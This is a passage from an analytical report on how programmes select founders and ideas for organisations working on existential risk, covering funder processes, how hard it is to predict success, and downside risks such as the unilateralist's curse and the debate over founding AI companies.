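| Quick ratings | about 50 | 120 |
| Evidence, ways to fail, simple cost model | about 15 | 130 |
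| Expert interviews and main uncertainties | about 10 | 150 |
| Detailed research | 2–4 | 700–900 |

In the quick round, two researchers independently rate each idea, taking 2 to 12 minutes over it. For each idea that survives, they spend 40 minutes on the evidence, half an hour on a rough estimate of cost-effectiveness, and 15 minutes scoring the ways a charity might fail. Next they interview at least one expert per idea and spend an hour and a half on each consideration that could rule it out. They spend more than 60% of the total time on the last stage, in which they trace each step from the charity's work to its benefits, compare countries, and judge whether there is room for another organisation.

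For global health policy, Charity Entrepreneurship required an idea to be at least five times as cost-effective as the Against Malaria Foundation and the other charities that the evaluator GiveWell rates highest. The next priorities, in order, are strong evidence, few ways for the charity to fail, variety among the final choices, and the highest expected value.

In 2020, researchers began with more than 1,000 ideas across four cause areas and aimed to cut them to around 100, according to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Idea Sort Report*.

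Some of this method is hard to transfer to existential risk. No charity has a measured effect on extinction risk that could serve as the bar, and Rethink Priorities noted that empirical studies typically don't exist for the kinds of project it considers. But researchers in any field can interview experts and look for likely causes of failure. Charity Entrepreneurship applied its method to this area in 2022, when it researched health security, which includes protection against dangerous pathogens. Its *Rigorously prioritizing the top health security (biosecurity) ideas* argues that longtermist causes need rigorous comparison of ideas more than most causes do.

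### Testing applicants

Charity Entrepreneurship's *Join Our Incubation Program* tells applicants that potential matters more than experience. The incubator looks for dedication to doing good, ambition, a drive to learn, and the grit to continue when things go badly, rather than a particular degree or career. It says that about half of its most successful founders didn't think they should apply. This may encourage modest people, but it doesn't show that self-doubt predicts success, because there are no figures for the founders who did badly.

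Charity Entrepreneurship selects participants in five stages:

1. Applicants fill in a form, answer two short questions and upload a CV, which takes about half an hour.
2. In a three-hour test task, they use a framework to compare their own best career options.
3. They record answers to general and situational questions for half an hour.
4. They complete a second test task.
5. They have an hour-long video interview about their behaviour and preferences, and how they think about evidence and impact.

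The career exercise is a clever choice because it shows staff how applicants weigh options, and it may also persuade some applicants that they would rather do something else.

The 2019 round also had five stages, but required more time. Charity Entrepreneurship (2019) estimated that the first test task alone took about five hours, and it interviewed candidates live twice. It accepted 17 of 145 applicants, and 13 took part. Staff spent about 213 hours on selection, or 12 to 13 hours per accepted applicant.

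Interview and test-task results correlated at only about 0.2. Charity Entrepreneurship suggested that the interviews and tasks had measured different abilities, as it had intended, but one or both may also have been unreliable. Since only people who did well early on reached the later stages, the remaining applicants were probably more alike than the original 145, which tends to weaken a correlation.

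In 2019, Charity Entrepreneurship's staff spent about 60 hours reading 145 written applications. By 2022 the pool had grown to more than 1,000 applicants, according to Alexandra Bos, who started Catalyze and reports that she reached roughly the top 3%. Reading 1,000 applications at the 2019 rate would take more than 400 hours, which may be one reason for the recorded interview.

Catalyze has to judge people and ideas together, because its researchers arrive with proposals for organisations. Its plan for the pilot, written in 2023, had separate criteria for each:

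- Every participant should be ambitious about doing good, share the programme's values and be easy to work with.
- Researchers also need a good academic or engineering record, a strong understanding of AI safety, an aptitude for managing research and a promising proposal.
- Generalists need about two years of project management or more, and strong problem-solving skills. Ideally, they have already started something successful.
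- A proposal needs a clear path to impact and room to grow. Staff make a first selection, and a panel of experts with differing opinions judges how promising the rest are.

A mixed panel makes sense in AI safety, where one respected researcher may think another's whole approach is useless. Such a panel could still favour proposals nobody objects to over one that a single expert thinks is brilliant, unless the organisers look at how much opinions differ, as Rethink Priorities did.

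Catalyze's three criteria for proposals don't include downside risk. Catalyze hoped to keep new organisations from speeding up dangerous AI work mainly by choosing founders with the right values and helping them write legal charters that make it harder to drift away from safety. This approach depends heavily on judging founders' values, which are easier to fake than experience such as two years of project management.

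### How many suitable founders there are

The best data on the supply of founders come from the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project. In June 2020 it sent two surveys and received more than 250 responses from people who described themselves as current or possible longtermist entrepreneurs. Fewer than 25 had a strong record in both longtermism and entrepreneurship. Most of the others showed early signs of enterprise but had no strong record in either.

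In early 2021 the team interviewed 40 potential founders at length and reached a similar estimate of one to three dozen people with both kinds of experience. This only weakly supports the earlier estimate, because most interviewees came from the survey. The team had also promoted the survey only moderately and suspected it had missed a lot of people.

Survey respondents often said they lacked access to funding or time to work on their ideas. In the interviews, however, most people said money wasn't the constraint, although some didn't know how to reach funders without the right contacts. The team concluded that people more often lacked a structure to work in and advisers who could help them think.

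A matchmaking pilot in spring 2021 tested whether people would take on someone else's idea. The team chose 15 promising ideas from existing lists and looked for a "patron" for each, a respected person who could advise whoever took it up. It then approached 50 possible founders. About 90% replied, 22% offered to advise, and 12 people (24%) applied to lead a project.

This is an impressive response to a cold approach about starting an organisation, but only one of the 15 ideas reached the point where its patron evaluated candidates. Some patrons lost enthusiasm as they discussed the details. Other ideas needed more research, or more support than a team with an uncertain future could promise. The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project found hardly any ideas that were clearly good, ready to start and backed by a patron. It found almost none that would suit a conventional startup founder, who expects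 to build a product, get quick feedback and grow.

The pilot suggests that a shortage of developed ideas can limit a programme even when capable people are willing to start organisations. However, it had only twelve applicants and few finished plans, too few to show whether the shortage of ideas or of founders is worse.

One critic thought the project had defined suitable founders too narrowly. The critic pointed out that Nick Bostrom had not founded a similar organisation before the Future of Humanity Institute, and that the founders of GiveWell and the Centre for Effective Altruism were also new to the job. The critic added that there would be less need for an incubator if plenty of experienced people already existed. Leung agreed that an ecosystem doesn't need many experienced founders at the start. She said the team had been counting people who could start a substantial organisation right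 away, and that communities and foundries could help make up for the shortage.

Another commenter distinguished general experience from knowledge of the field. When Dropbox began, nobody was an expert on storing files online, so its founders could become the experts by doing the work. Newcomers to AI or biology can't catch up so easily, and their mistakes could do more damage. On this view, Bostrom is a poor counterexample, because he lacked experience as a founder but knew his subject very well.

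When Snodin's team looked for people to lead a project on careers in US policy, it also found few candidates who knew much about such careers. Snodin was pessimistic about the supply of founders, but only tentatively, because his team completed a full search for just one project and couldn't offer much financial security, which may have put off the most experienced people.

### Finding a co-founder

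Many programmes try to find two founders for each venture. Pairing founders was one of the two ideas behind Charity Entrepreneurship's 2020 programme, and alumni name it when staff ask what they valued most.

Programmes usually have potential co-founders work together before they commit. Charity Entrepreneurship's training programme includes 42 projects that participants do with partners, and staff help them choose a co-founder. Catalyze's online phase had the same purpose. These exercises can show whether two people divide work sensibly and can disagree without falling out, but they are less likely to show how the pair would behave if a grant fell through.

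Catalyze also wanted partners with complementary skills, so it recruited researchers and generalists separately. Ten researchers and ten generalists can form 100 mixed pairs, while eight of each can form only 64, so cutting participants by a fifth removes more than a third of the possible matches. Catalyze gave a similar reason for not shrinking its cohort from 20 to 16, although it had no figures for how often a match succeeds. It listed poor fit between co-founders among the more likely reasons its ventures might fail, and aimed for at least three in five participants to find a partner they were still working with four months after the programme.

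BlueDot found no co-founders among the seven people in its first incubator group. This was a poor test of matching, because BlueDot had not selected them for how well they might work together. It had invited them to an intensive course and changed the plan when they arrived. The group included technical people, policy specialists and generalists, and by Friday they had produced six documents, each setting out a problem and a solution. Most participants may therefore have been heading towards projects of their own.

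Having fewer ideas to choose from probably makes matching easier. Charity Entrepreneurship offers each cohort five or six ideas, so participants can quickly see who shares their interests. Catalyze's researchers bring the ideas, and a generalist has to decide which researcher to join. BlueDot planned to interview applicants and narrow the choice by running separate tracks for policy, research and business ventures.

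Asking applicants to bring a partner, as BlueDot now does, spares the programme the difficult task of matching founders, but it favours people who already know someone willing to quit a job to start an organisation with them. Newcomers and people outside the main hubs are less likely to know such a person, and they may gain most from an introduction.

The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project's autumn 2020 fellowship did a little better at matching, although this wasn't a priority. Four of the nine fellows who finished had formed two pairs. The organisers recommended that any future round put more effort into matching.

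### Whether founders should like risk

Even when a candidate has the right skills and a willing partner, a programme has to decide what temperament it wants in a founder. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd argues that the traits of a good founder and concern about catastrophe seldom go together. He thinks people who worry about AI tend to be sceptical, cautious and drawn to theory, whereas winning over investors and launching a product quickly require a different style. He wants the field to compensate by trying harder to attract people who tolerate risk.

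A commenter on his essay replied that founders in AI safety ought to be risk-averse. Investors can't lose more than they put in, and a single success can cover the losses from many failures, so they like bold founders. If an investor puts 1 unit into each of ten companies, and nine fail while one returns 20, the profit is 10. If one of the nine failures also does 30 units of damage to the rest of the world, the investor still makes 10, but the world as a whole is 20 worse off. In the commenter's view, the possible harm from an AI safety organisation is as unlimited as the possible benefit, so funders can't count on a few big successes to outweigh the harm done by the rest.

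Kidd doubted that most AI safety startups could do that much damage, because the rest of the economy already puts so much effort into making AI more capable. He made exceptions for a new frontier AI company and a toxic advocacy group. He added that even if founders should be cautious, the field should do more for the few competent ones who care deeply about safety.

Neither of them offered data on founders' temperaments. The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project's survey fits Kidd's claim that the combination is rare, but it measured track records, and people can lack experience for many reasons besides personality.

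They may also be talking about different risks. Someone can give up a good salary for an uncertain grant and still refuse to publish research that might help a terrorist. A programme should probably look for people who would do both, and a general question about appetite for risk wouldn't identify them. Leung came close to this position when she answered the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project's critic, who thought that worries about harm were overblown. She accepted that founders might take on projects that could go wrong, but wanted them to show that they had thought about the harm and found reasonable ways to reduce it. She expected most funders in effective altruism to then support a project if its likely benefits were still high.

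## How do funders decide, and can success be predicted?

Completing an incubator doesn't guarantee that a venture gets money, because funders make their own selection. At the end of the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project's fellowship in autumn 2020, seven groups of founders could pitch to a panel of four grantmakers. Five applied and three received offers, but only one person took the money and carried on. The project's leaders, who had worked with the fellows for ten weeks, later admitted that their enthusiasm for the fellows had blind spots.

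### Applying to Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving issues calls for proposals on particular subjects. Founders first submit a short expression of interest, limited to 300 words in Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* in early 2025 and 500 words in the Coefficient Giving biosecurity call that closed in May 2026. In the 2025 call, staff aimed to respond within two weeks. If staff are interested, one of them, called the investigator, examines the project, questions the applicant and submits the grant for conditional approval. Sometimes the investigator has to revisit the proposal with the applicant and resubmit it.

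After conditional approval, Coefficient Giving's grants team still has to collect details and check for legal restrictions. Coefficient Giving then formally recommends the grant to a funding partner. The company that employs most of its staff generally doesn't pay grants directly.

The 2025 call offered about $40 million over five months, with more available if enough good applications arrived. It covered anything from credits for using AI models to seed funding for new research organisations. A separate call, Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, supports training, events and other field-building. Both individuals and organisations can apply. According to the listing *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*, applicants can expect most decisions within three months.

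Coefficient Giving hoped to keep its AI governance funding call open indefinitely. According to a copy of the call's page on Longterm Wiki, it closed the call on 25 January 2026 and moved staff time towards finding and filling gaps itself. This may well produce better projects, but it makes it harder for founders the staff have never heard of to get funding.

Open Philanthropy let programme officers make up to 10% of their grants through a much shorter process with basic checks, so an unusual project could get funded even if only one person was convinced it was worthwhile.

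### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund advises donors, mainly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, on which grants to make. For 2026 it expected to distribute $20–40 million, including $10–20 million through its main track and $2–4 million through each of two smaller tracks, on freedom and fairness. Companies must already have incorporated, and nonprofits need charity status or a fiscal sponsor.

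The fund combines the judgements of several evaluators, or "recommenders", without asking them to agree:

1. Applicants fill in one form, which also requests a Speculation Grant. This is early money from one of a group of trusted people with their own budgets. Longterm Wiki's copy of the fund's page puts their number at about 40 and their combined budget at roughly $20 million.
2. Each recommender estimates how much good the first dollar would do for an applicant, at what sum more money would stop being useful, and how quickly the value falls in between.
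3. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their estimates.
4. Tallinn makes similar estimates about the recommenders, to show how much he wants to rely on each of them.
5. Software simulates the spending. In an earlier version, it gave $1,000 at a time to the recommender Tallinn valued most at that point, who passed it to the applicant they valued most. It then lowered both values and repeated the step until the money ran out.
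6. Tallinn can make final adjustments.

An application normally needs a Speculation Grant to qualify for evaluation. Over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one, so this figure is not an acceptance rate.

The amount a venture requests strongly affects how much it receives. For example, a recommender might value the first dollar to each of two ventures at 10 and assume that the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero at $100,000 for one venture and $1 million for the other. If the recommender stops when another dollar is worth less than 5, the first venture gets $50,000 and the second gets $500,000. Founders therefore gain from making a credible case for a large budget. Recommenders can correct for this by changing the shape of the curve, but one recommender from an earlier round thought their corrections were far too small.

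One enthusiastic recommender can be enough to get a venture funded. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $46,000 from the main track and $1,561,000 from the freedom track for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an old AI safety nonprofit. Recommenders may leave a favourite for someone else to fund, so the gap doesn't measure how much the two groups disagreed. The 2025 round also had a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's valuations. It accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended. The fund had forecast a total of $10–20 million.

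Organisations that help founders got small sums in that round: $74,000 for Catalyze Impact and $53,000 for Seldon Labs. The largest listed recommendation was $2,035,000, for the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development.

### Donor circles, open platforms and investors

In a seed funding circle, several donors hear the same founders pitch, discuss the pitch and decide separately what to give. Graduates of Charity Entrepreneurship pitch to such a network at the end of the programme. Founders don't have to arrange separate meetings with each donor, and donors can share the work of checking a plan. However, donors who have discussed a pitch no longer judge it independently, so one confident sceptic can persuade most of the circle not to give.

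On Manifund, founders post their proposals in public, and anyone can ask questions or offer money. The comments on Seldon Labs' page include Segerie's question about counterfactual impact, but also a "hard vouch" for the team with little evidence. Austin Chen of Manifund approved the project and commented that he was happy that Mox, a workspace in San Francisco, had hosted Seldon's first cohort. In a small field, people who know a team well enough to vouch for it are often connected to it, but when the page is public, other donors can at least see the connection.

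Companies can also raise money with a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity), a standard contract that Y Combinator introduced in 2013. The investor pays now and receives shares later, usually when the company first sells shares at an agreed price. Most SAFEs cap the company valuation used to calculate how many shares the investor receives. Suppose an investor pays $100,000 under a $5 million cap that includes all the SAFE money already raised. If the company later sells shares at or above that valuation, the investor gets 2% of the company before the new investors' money comes in. If the new investors buy 20% of the company, the 2% shrinks to 1.6%.

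Unlike a loan, a SAFE has no interest and no repayment date, and if the company closes, the investor will probably lose most or all of the money. This suits a founder who has nothing to sell yet, but the investor profits only if the company becomes valuable, which can put commercial pressure on the company's aims. Seldon used a SAFE to raise money for its second batch. The Survival and Flourishing Fund decides case by case whether to offer a company an investment or a grant.

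### Many failures for a few successes

In *Hits-based Giving* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, applied an investor's reasoning to philanthropy, arguing that a funder should accept many failures if a few successes are large enough to make up for them. He wrote that Open Philanthropy was willing to support work more than 90% likely to fail, as long as its expected value was high enough. He also argued that a funder looking for such projects shouldn't insist on strong evidence or expert agreement beforehand, because the best opportunities may have neither.

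If each grant has a 5% chance of a great success, ten grants have about a 60% chance of producing none (0.95¹⁰), and fifty grants have about an 8% chance. A small funder can therefore follow this strategy correctly for years without a great success, and nobody could easily tell whether the funder had been unlucky or had chosen badly.

Even funders who accept this argument often prefer to fund founders for a few months and then review their progress, rather than give them plenty of money and leave them alone. The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project's panel offered one fellow $53,000 for six months of research on physical hazards and productivity, with the same amount again if the work went well. It offered a team $30,000 for three months, and invited another fellow to apply for $16,000 to support a career change. The panel limited its offers because it didn't fully trust the fellows to make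 their ideas work without supervision, not because it lacked money, as it had set aside more than $300,000.

The project's leaders found that funders worried more about harm than ordinary startup investors do. A short grant lets a funder stop a project that is going wrong. A commenter on the leaders' retrospective thought this option mattered more than preventing every mistake in advance, except when a project would do great damage from the start. Founders are also more likely to listen to a funder who talks to them regularly.

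Funders also review established organisations. Open Philanthropy commonly checked in with grantees every six months and investigated again before renewing a grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund requires past recipients to submit a new application, which different people will probably read because the recommenders change each round.

### When checkpoints help

A checkpoint saves money only if the funder can learn something useful by then. Suppose a funder has $4 million, and each venture needs $400,000 to operate for two years. The funder could back ten ventures in full, or it could give each venture $100,000 for the first six months and the other $300,000 only to the more promising half. The second option costs $250,000 per venture on average, so the same budget can start sixteen.

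If the funder keeps 80% of the ventures that would eventually succeed, the second plan produces as many successes as backing 12.8 ventures in full. If the choice at six months is no better than a coin toss, the plan produces only as many as backing eight, which is worse than having no checkpoint. The plan breaks even if the funder keeps 62.5% of the ventures that would succeed.

Six months is often too early to tell whether a new organisation will succeed. By then, a research group may have only hired two people and written a plan, and a policy group may still be waiting for its first meeting with a minister.

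Founders with short runways also spend more of their time applying for funding. A founder with a six-month grant who expects the next decision to take three months has to apply halfway through, with little work to show. A Survival and Flourishing Fund round takes six to eight months, at least as long as the grant itself. A Speculation Grant can help, since most organisations receive the money within a month of approval, but the founder still has to write the application and answer questions.

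A small grant can keep a venture going without giving it enough money to do its work. The $53,000 offered to the fellow would pay one person for six months but leave little for a colleague. Few experienced people will leave a secure job for one that may end in half a year, so the founder may have to hire someone weaker, or nobody. The venture then looks unpromising at the checkpoint partly because its grant was so small and short. Seldon's $53,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, if split among the five to ten teams in its second batch, would have given each about $5,000 to $11,000 and left nothing for staff. Seldon had other investors, but it still listed too few staff and too little time among the most likely reasons that batch might fail.

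Short grants make more sense for work with a deadline. One of the five grants in Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) gave Apart Research $200,000 for a six-month task force. Apart had until the European Union's AI Office gained enforcement powers in August to test how well AI models manipulate people. The five grants ranged from $63,000 to $500,000, and all went to groups that were already at work.

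A venture that loses a renewal doesn't always have to close at once. In at least one of its programmes, Coefficient Giving often gives groups it will stop supporting a final year of funding at the same level, though it doesn't promise to. Funders could reasonably make this standard for ventures that have hired staff.

### Predicting which companies succeed

Researchers have tested early judgements of new ventures most thoroughly on ordinary companies, because they can count sales and employees later. *Predicting entrepreneurial success is hard* (McKenzie and Sansone, 2019) studied the first year of YouWiN!, a Nigerian government competition. Nearly 24,000 people applied, and 1,200 won grants averaging about $50,000. The paper used data on more than 2,000 entrants to compare judges' business plan scores, simple statistical models and machine learning as ways to predict success.

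The judges' scores did not correlate with whether a firm survived, or with its employment, sales or profits three years later. A few facts about the founders, such as age, gender, ability and industry, had some predictive power. Machine learning did not noticeably improve on the simple models. All the methods predicted poorly, although the models were about twice as good as random selection at identifying the firms that did best.

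Most of these entrants had already reached the semi-finals, so the judges may have been able to recognise hopeless plans, but they couldn't rank the plans that were left, which is what a funder has to do with a shortlist.

*Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, by Erin Scott, Pian Shu and Roman Lubynsky (2020), found that experts predicted success better in some industries than in others. Experienced mentors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology read short descriptions of more than 500 new ventures, without meeting the founders, and said which ones interested them. In research-heavy fields such as medical devices and energy, the ventures that attracted more interest were more likely to bring a product to market. In consumer products and software, the mentors' interest predicted little. If this pattern carries over to organisations working on existential risk, specialists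 should be better at judging a new device for detecting pathogens than a new advocacy group.

Even a strong pattern across millions of people, such as the one Azoulay and colleagues found for founders' age, can be nearly useless for choosing an individual founder. If a 30-year-old founder has a 0.1% chance of reaching the fastest-growing group, a 50-year-old who is 1.8 times as likely to reach it has a 0.18% chance. A funder who backed only 50-year-olds would still choose a company outside the fastest-growing group more than 99% of the time.

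### Predicting who will do well in AI safety

The closest evidence from AI safety is about researchers. In LawrenceC's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023), an anonymous senior researcher rated 60 junior people they had met before 2021, all of whom already cared about AI safety. The senior researcher guessed in retrospect how promising each person had seemed, then rated how promising each seemed now, often after looking them up online. On a ten-point scale, the ratings changed by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.37.

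The average shows only that the rater wasn't generally too generous or too harsh. Someone who gave everybody the same middling score could do equally well by that measure. The standard deviation shows that individual ratings often moved by a point or more, which is a lot when most scores fell between 5 and 8. The rater had first rated the two people they now considered the best as "somewhat above average" and "below average".

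These figures don't reveal the correlation between the early and later ratings. For that, one also needs to know how widely the scores were spread. If both sets of ratings had the same standard deviation *s*, and their correlation was *r*, then:

standard deviation of the change = *s* × √(2(1 − *r*))

If the spread *s* is 1, a change of 1.37 means a correlation of about 0.06, so the first impression would be almost uninformative. If *s* is 1.5, the correlation is about 0.58, so it would be quite informative. Both spreads are plausible for scores that mostly lie between 5 and 8.

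There are other reasons for caution. The same person gave both ratings, partly from memory, so knowing how someone's career had gone could have influenced the guess about the first meeting. The later rating is also still an opinion about promise. An incubator sees much more of people in eight weeks than anyone can in a single conversation. And the 60 people were would-be researchers, so the ratings can't show how well anyone predicts who will raise money, hire staff and run an organisation.

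Beth Barnes, a founder who contributed to LawrenceC's post, never got an interview for an internship at a big technology company, and managers at an AI laboratory discussed firing her. She later ran the evaluations project that became METR. Her case was chosen because she succeeded, so it doesn't show how often selectors make such mistakes. As a manager, Barnes herself felt very uncertain about most hiring decisions, even after long work trials. She wanted to know how fast people would improve, which was harder to assess than their present skill, and their performance seemed to depend heavily on how much attention she gave them.

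### What a weak prediction is worth

If a funder's scores had a correlation of 0.3 with how well ventures eventually do, they would account for 9% of the variation in outcomes (0.3 squared). If two ventures were picked at random, the one with the higher score would do better about 60% of the time.

That is poor for choosing between two finalists, but more useful for sorting a large pool. The next table assumes 100 applicants, a correlation of 0.3, and scores and outcomes that follow a bell curve or can be rescaled to follow one.

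| Ventures backed | Of the ten best, found with scores | Of the ten best, found at random |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 2.2 | 1 |
| 25 | about 4.4 | 2.5 |
| 50 | about 7.1 | 5 |

A funder that backs the ten highest scorers finds more than twice as many of the best ventures as it would by choosing at random, but still misses nearly eight of them. Missing them is a serious loss if a few ventures account for most of the good.

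Programmes can easily underestimate how well their selection scores predict success, because they usually follow only the applicants they accept. These applicants all have high scores, which weakens the correlation between score and success. For example, a correlation of 0.3 among all applicants falls to about 0.13 among the top-scoring tenth, where scores seem to account for less than 2% of the variation in success. A programme that saw this figure might wrongly abandon a test that was keeping out weak applicants.

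Following up rejected applicants gives a better estimate, but accepted founders also received money and advice, which may have changed their results. Near-miss comparisons are meant to address this.

Using more evaluators can improve predictions if they don't all make the same mistakes. If four evaluators' scores each have a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome and 0.4 with one another, their average has a correlation of about 0.4 with the outcome. This is a reason to average scores, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's simulated recommender does. But averages hide disagreement, so it seems sensible that the fund also lets individuals back their favourites.

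Backing many ventures protects a funder against poor predictions, but leaves less money for each. With $5 million, a funder can give ten ventures $500,000 each or fifty ventures $100,000 each. In the example above, funding fifty reaches about three times as many of the best ventures, but $100,000 may be too little for them to do much. A large funder can afford to start many ventures and then give generously to those with good results. An incubator with places for only five teams should probably use its scores to reject clearly weak applicants, and treat small differences near the cut-off as luck.

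Backing more ventures has another drawback in this field, because a funder that supports fifty instead of ten is also likely to support more of the few that could do serious damage.

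## Can a venture meant to reduce risk do harm?

A venture meant to reduce risk can do harm. Kulveit (2019), in *How x-risk projects are different from startups*, warned that even a small team or funder can do enormous damage with a project meant to influence the long-term future. The worst projects might look like successes, because a competent team could carry out its plan and make the world worse in a way that isn't obvious. Kulveit didn't want to discourage people from starting or funding projects, but founders and funders do have to consider downside risk, the chance that a venture does harm beyond wasting its money.

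### How the harm happens

Some ventures speed up the development of the technology whose risks they aim to reduce. Getting AI systems to do what people want is a central aim of safety research, but it also makes the systems easier to sell. For example, nobody would buy a cleaning robot that sometimes injured babies, so a company that fixed this fault would make the robot easier to sell as well as safer.

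In biosecurity, facts that help people prepare for an attack can also help someone carry one out. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for such material after two studies that some people thought could help weapons makers. A new venture that publishes on its own website has no journal editor to screen its work.

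A venture that does its work badly can discredit its cause. The leaders of the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project feared that founders who carried out ambitious projects badly would "poison the well" for later attempts. For example, if the first group to brief a health ministry on engineered pandemics exaggerates the danger, the minister may refuse to meet the next group. Even competent work can do harm if it misleads people. A hypothetical example from the discussion of Kulveit's essay is a venture that persuades an international regulator to certify AI systems as safe before anyone knows how to test them.

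A weak venture also takes people and money from better ones, and it can use up the time of people outside it. Another commenter on Kulveit's essay mentioned Intentional Insights, an outreach group that members of the effective altruism movement had criticised at length in public. The commenter guessed that the critique had taken senior people several weeks. Someone else thought the community had handled the case well and suffered almost no damage.

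Drift is a slower problem, in which a venture founded to reduce risk gradually does more of whatever its customers, investors or donors will pay for.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even founders with good motives and no bias will start too many harmful projects if each of them decides alone. Suppose ten founders independently consider the same harmful project, and each has a 10% chance of misjudging it as good. The chance that all ten see the harm is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 65%. With *N* founders who each have a probability *p* of making the mistake, the formula is:

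chance that someone starts the project = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

When any member of a group can start a venture alone, whether it goes ahead depends on the most favourable opinion in the group, not the average one. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. Auctions have a similar problem, since the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

Real founders rarely judge independently, because many have read the same essays and talked to the same people. The next table compares four rules for the ten founders. "Partly shared" means that half the time all ten make the same judgement, and otherwise they judge independently. The last column covers a good project that each founder has a 10% chance of misjudging as harmful.

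| Rule | Harmful project starts (independent) | Harmful project starts (partly shared) | Good project blocked (independent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can start it | 65% | 38% | almost never |
| At least two must favour it | 26% | 18% | almost never |
| A majority must favour it | almost never | 5% | 0.2% |
| All ten must favour it | almost never | 5% | 65% |

Thinking alike lowers the risk when any founder can act alone, because there are fewer independent chances for someone to misjudge the project. But it also makes consulting each other less useful. Ten like-minded founders would vote for the harmful project 5% of the time, whereas ten independent ones would almost never do so.

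*Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes a 1985 analysis by Clemen and Winkler of how many independent experts would be as informative as a group whose errors are correlated. If the errors of any two of *J* experts have a correlation of *ρ*, the group is equivalent to *J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)*ρ*) independent experts. At a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and a group of any size is equivalent to fewer than two. A founder who has already asked three friends in the field would therefore probably learn more from a critic with a different background than from a fourth friend.

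A founder who can't consult anyone can still require a higher estimated value before acting. In one version of the model, a lone decision-maker should act whenever the estimated value is above zero. With two people able to act, each should wait for an estimate at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and with four, at least 1. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) acknowledge in an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, that the calculation gets much harder when people share information and don't know how many others there are.

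*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* takes this reasoning further with a case in which several people decide separately whether to publish a risky paper that is as likely to be good as bad. A person's decision matters only if nobody else publishes. It seems that the person should then stay silent too, because everyone else must have seen a reason not to publish. But if everyone reasons like this, nobody can infer from the others' silence what they saw.

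People can reduce the risk of publishing something harmful by acting on a favourable impression only some of the time. If 15 people each have impressions that are right 75% of the time, each should publish in about 15% of the cases where the paper looks good. Someone would then publish a harmful paper about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone followed their first impression, but there would be an 18% chance that nobody publishes a good paper. A majority vote would make either mistake less than 2% of the time, so talking to other people works much better than reasoning alone.

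Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who thought a project was bad may never have gained the skills to carry it out, so a vote among those able to do it favours going ahead. An incubator's participants have a similar bias. A founder who finds an apparently obvious gap should look for people who considered filling it and decided not to.

The opposite danger is that one person can veto a good project. If all ten founders have to agree, at least one will block a good project 65% of the time. Few ventures need everybody's consent, but some depend on a single funder, regulator or laboratory. An influential funder that shares its doubts with other funders may stop a good project without knowing it.

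There is also a historical objection. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* quotes Bostrom and colleagues' admission that a principle of going along with the group might not have improved history. For example, most people with access to the Pentagon Papers presumably thought that Daniel Ellsberg shouldn't leak them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority.

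In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) thinks extra caution matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, where no later stage is likely to catch a mistake. By contrast, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the problem. Similarly, a market economy benefits from entrepreneurs who try ideas that most people think are worthless. On this view, founders of a course on AI policy can mostly go ahead and try it, but founders who plan to work with pathogens or train frontier models need other people's judgement first.

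### OpenAI, Anthropic and Mechanize

A commenter on Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* asked whether the central examples of such founders weren't the people who started OpenAI, Anthropic and arguably DeepMind. Kidd answered with a list of research groups, training programmes and smaller companies. The question is still fair, because OpenAI and Anthropic are by far the largest ventures that people worried about AI have created, and nobody has settled whether they reduced the risk.

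Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. They worried about leaving the technology to Google, which owned DeepMind. OpenAI added a profit-seeking subsidiary in 2019 to raise money for computing, and turned it into a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit's control in 2025. In 2021, former OpenAI employees led by Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic to build advanced models and make them safe.

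This sequence looks a lot like the unilateralist's curse. Each group of founders only had to believe it would be more careful than existing companies, and each added another competitor.

*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* quotes Oliver Habryka, who saw Anthropic's plan as doing a lot of research that makes AI more capable, gaining influence, and then behaving more responsibly than everyone else. He said the plan depended heavily on trusting Anthropic's leaders, though he didn't think it was bound to fail. Other critics say Anthropic's early researchers sped up AI development and gave poor safety reasons for doing so.

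The argument for Anthropic is that somebody will build advanced AI systems anyway, so it is better if some of the builders care about safety. Those builders can study the most capable models, show rivals that precautions are practical and speak to governments with more authority than outsiders. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Holden Karnofsky described 39 projects he wanted to see and said that for many people, working at a company like Anthropic will be the best way to steer AI in a good direction. He had joined Anthropic that year and his wife is its president, so he has a large financial stake in the company.

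Both sides could be partly right. One commenter in an online debate guessed that if an average AI company does 100 units of harm per dollar, Anthropic does 75, though the commenter was uncertain by several orders of magnitude. If the guess is right, moving a dollar from an average rival to Anthropic would reduce harm by 25 units, while a new dollar that Anthropic attracted into the industry would add 75. So to justify its founding, a new AI company that is safer than its competitors must also take business from them or change how they behave.

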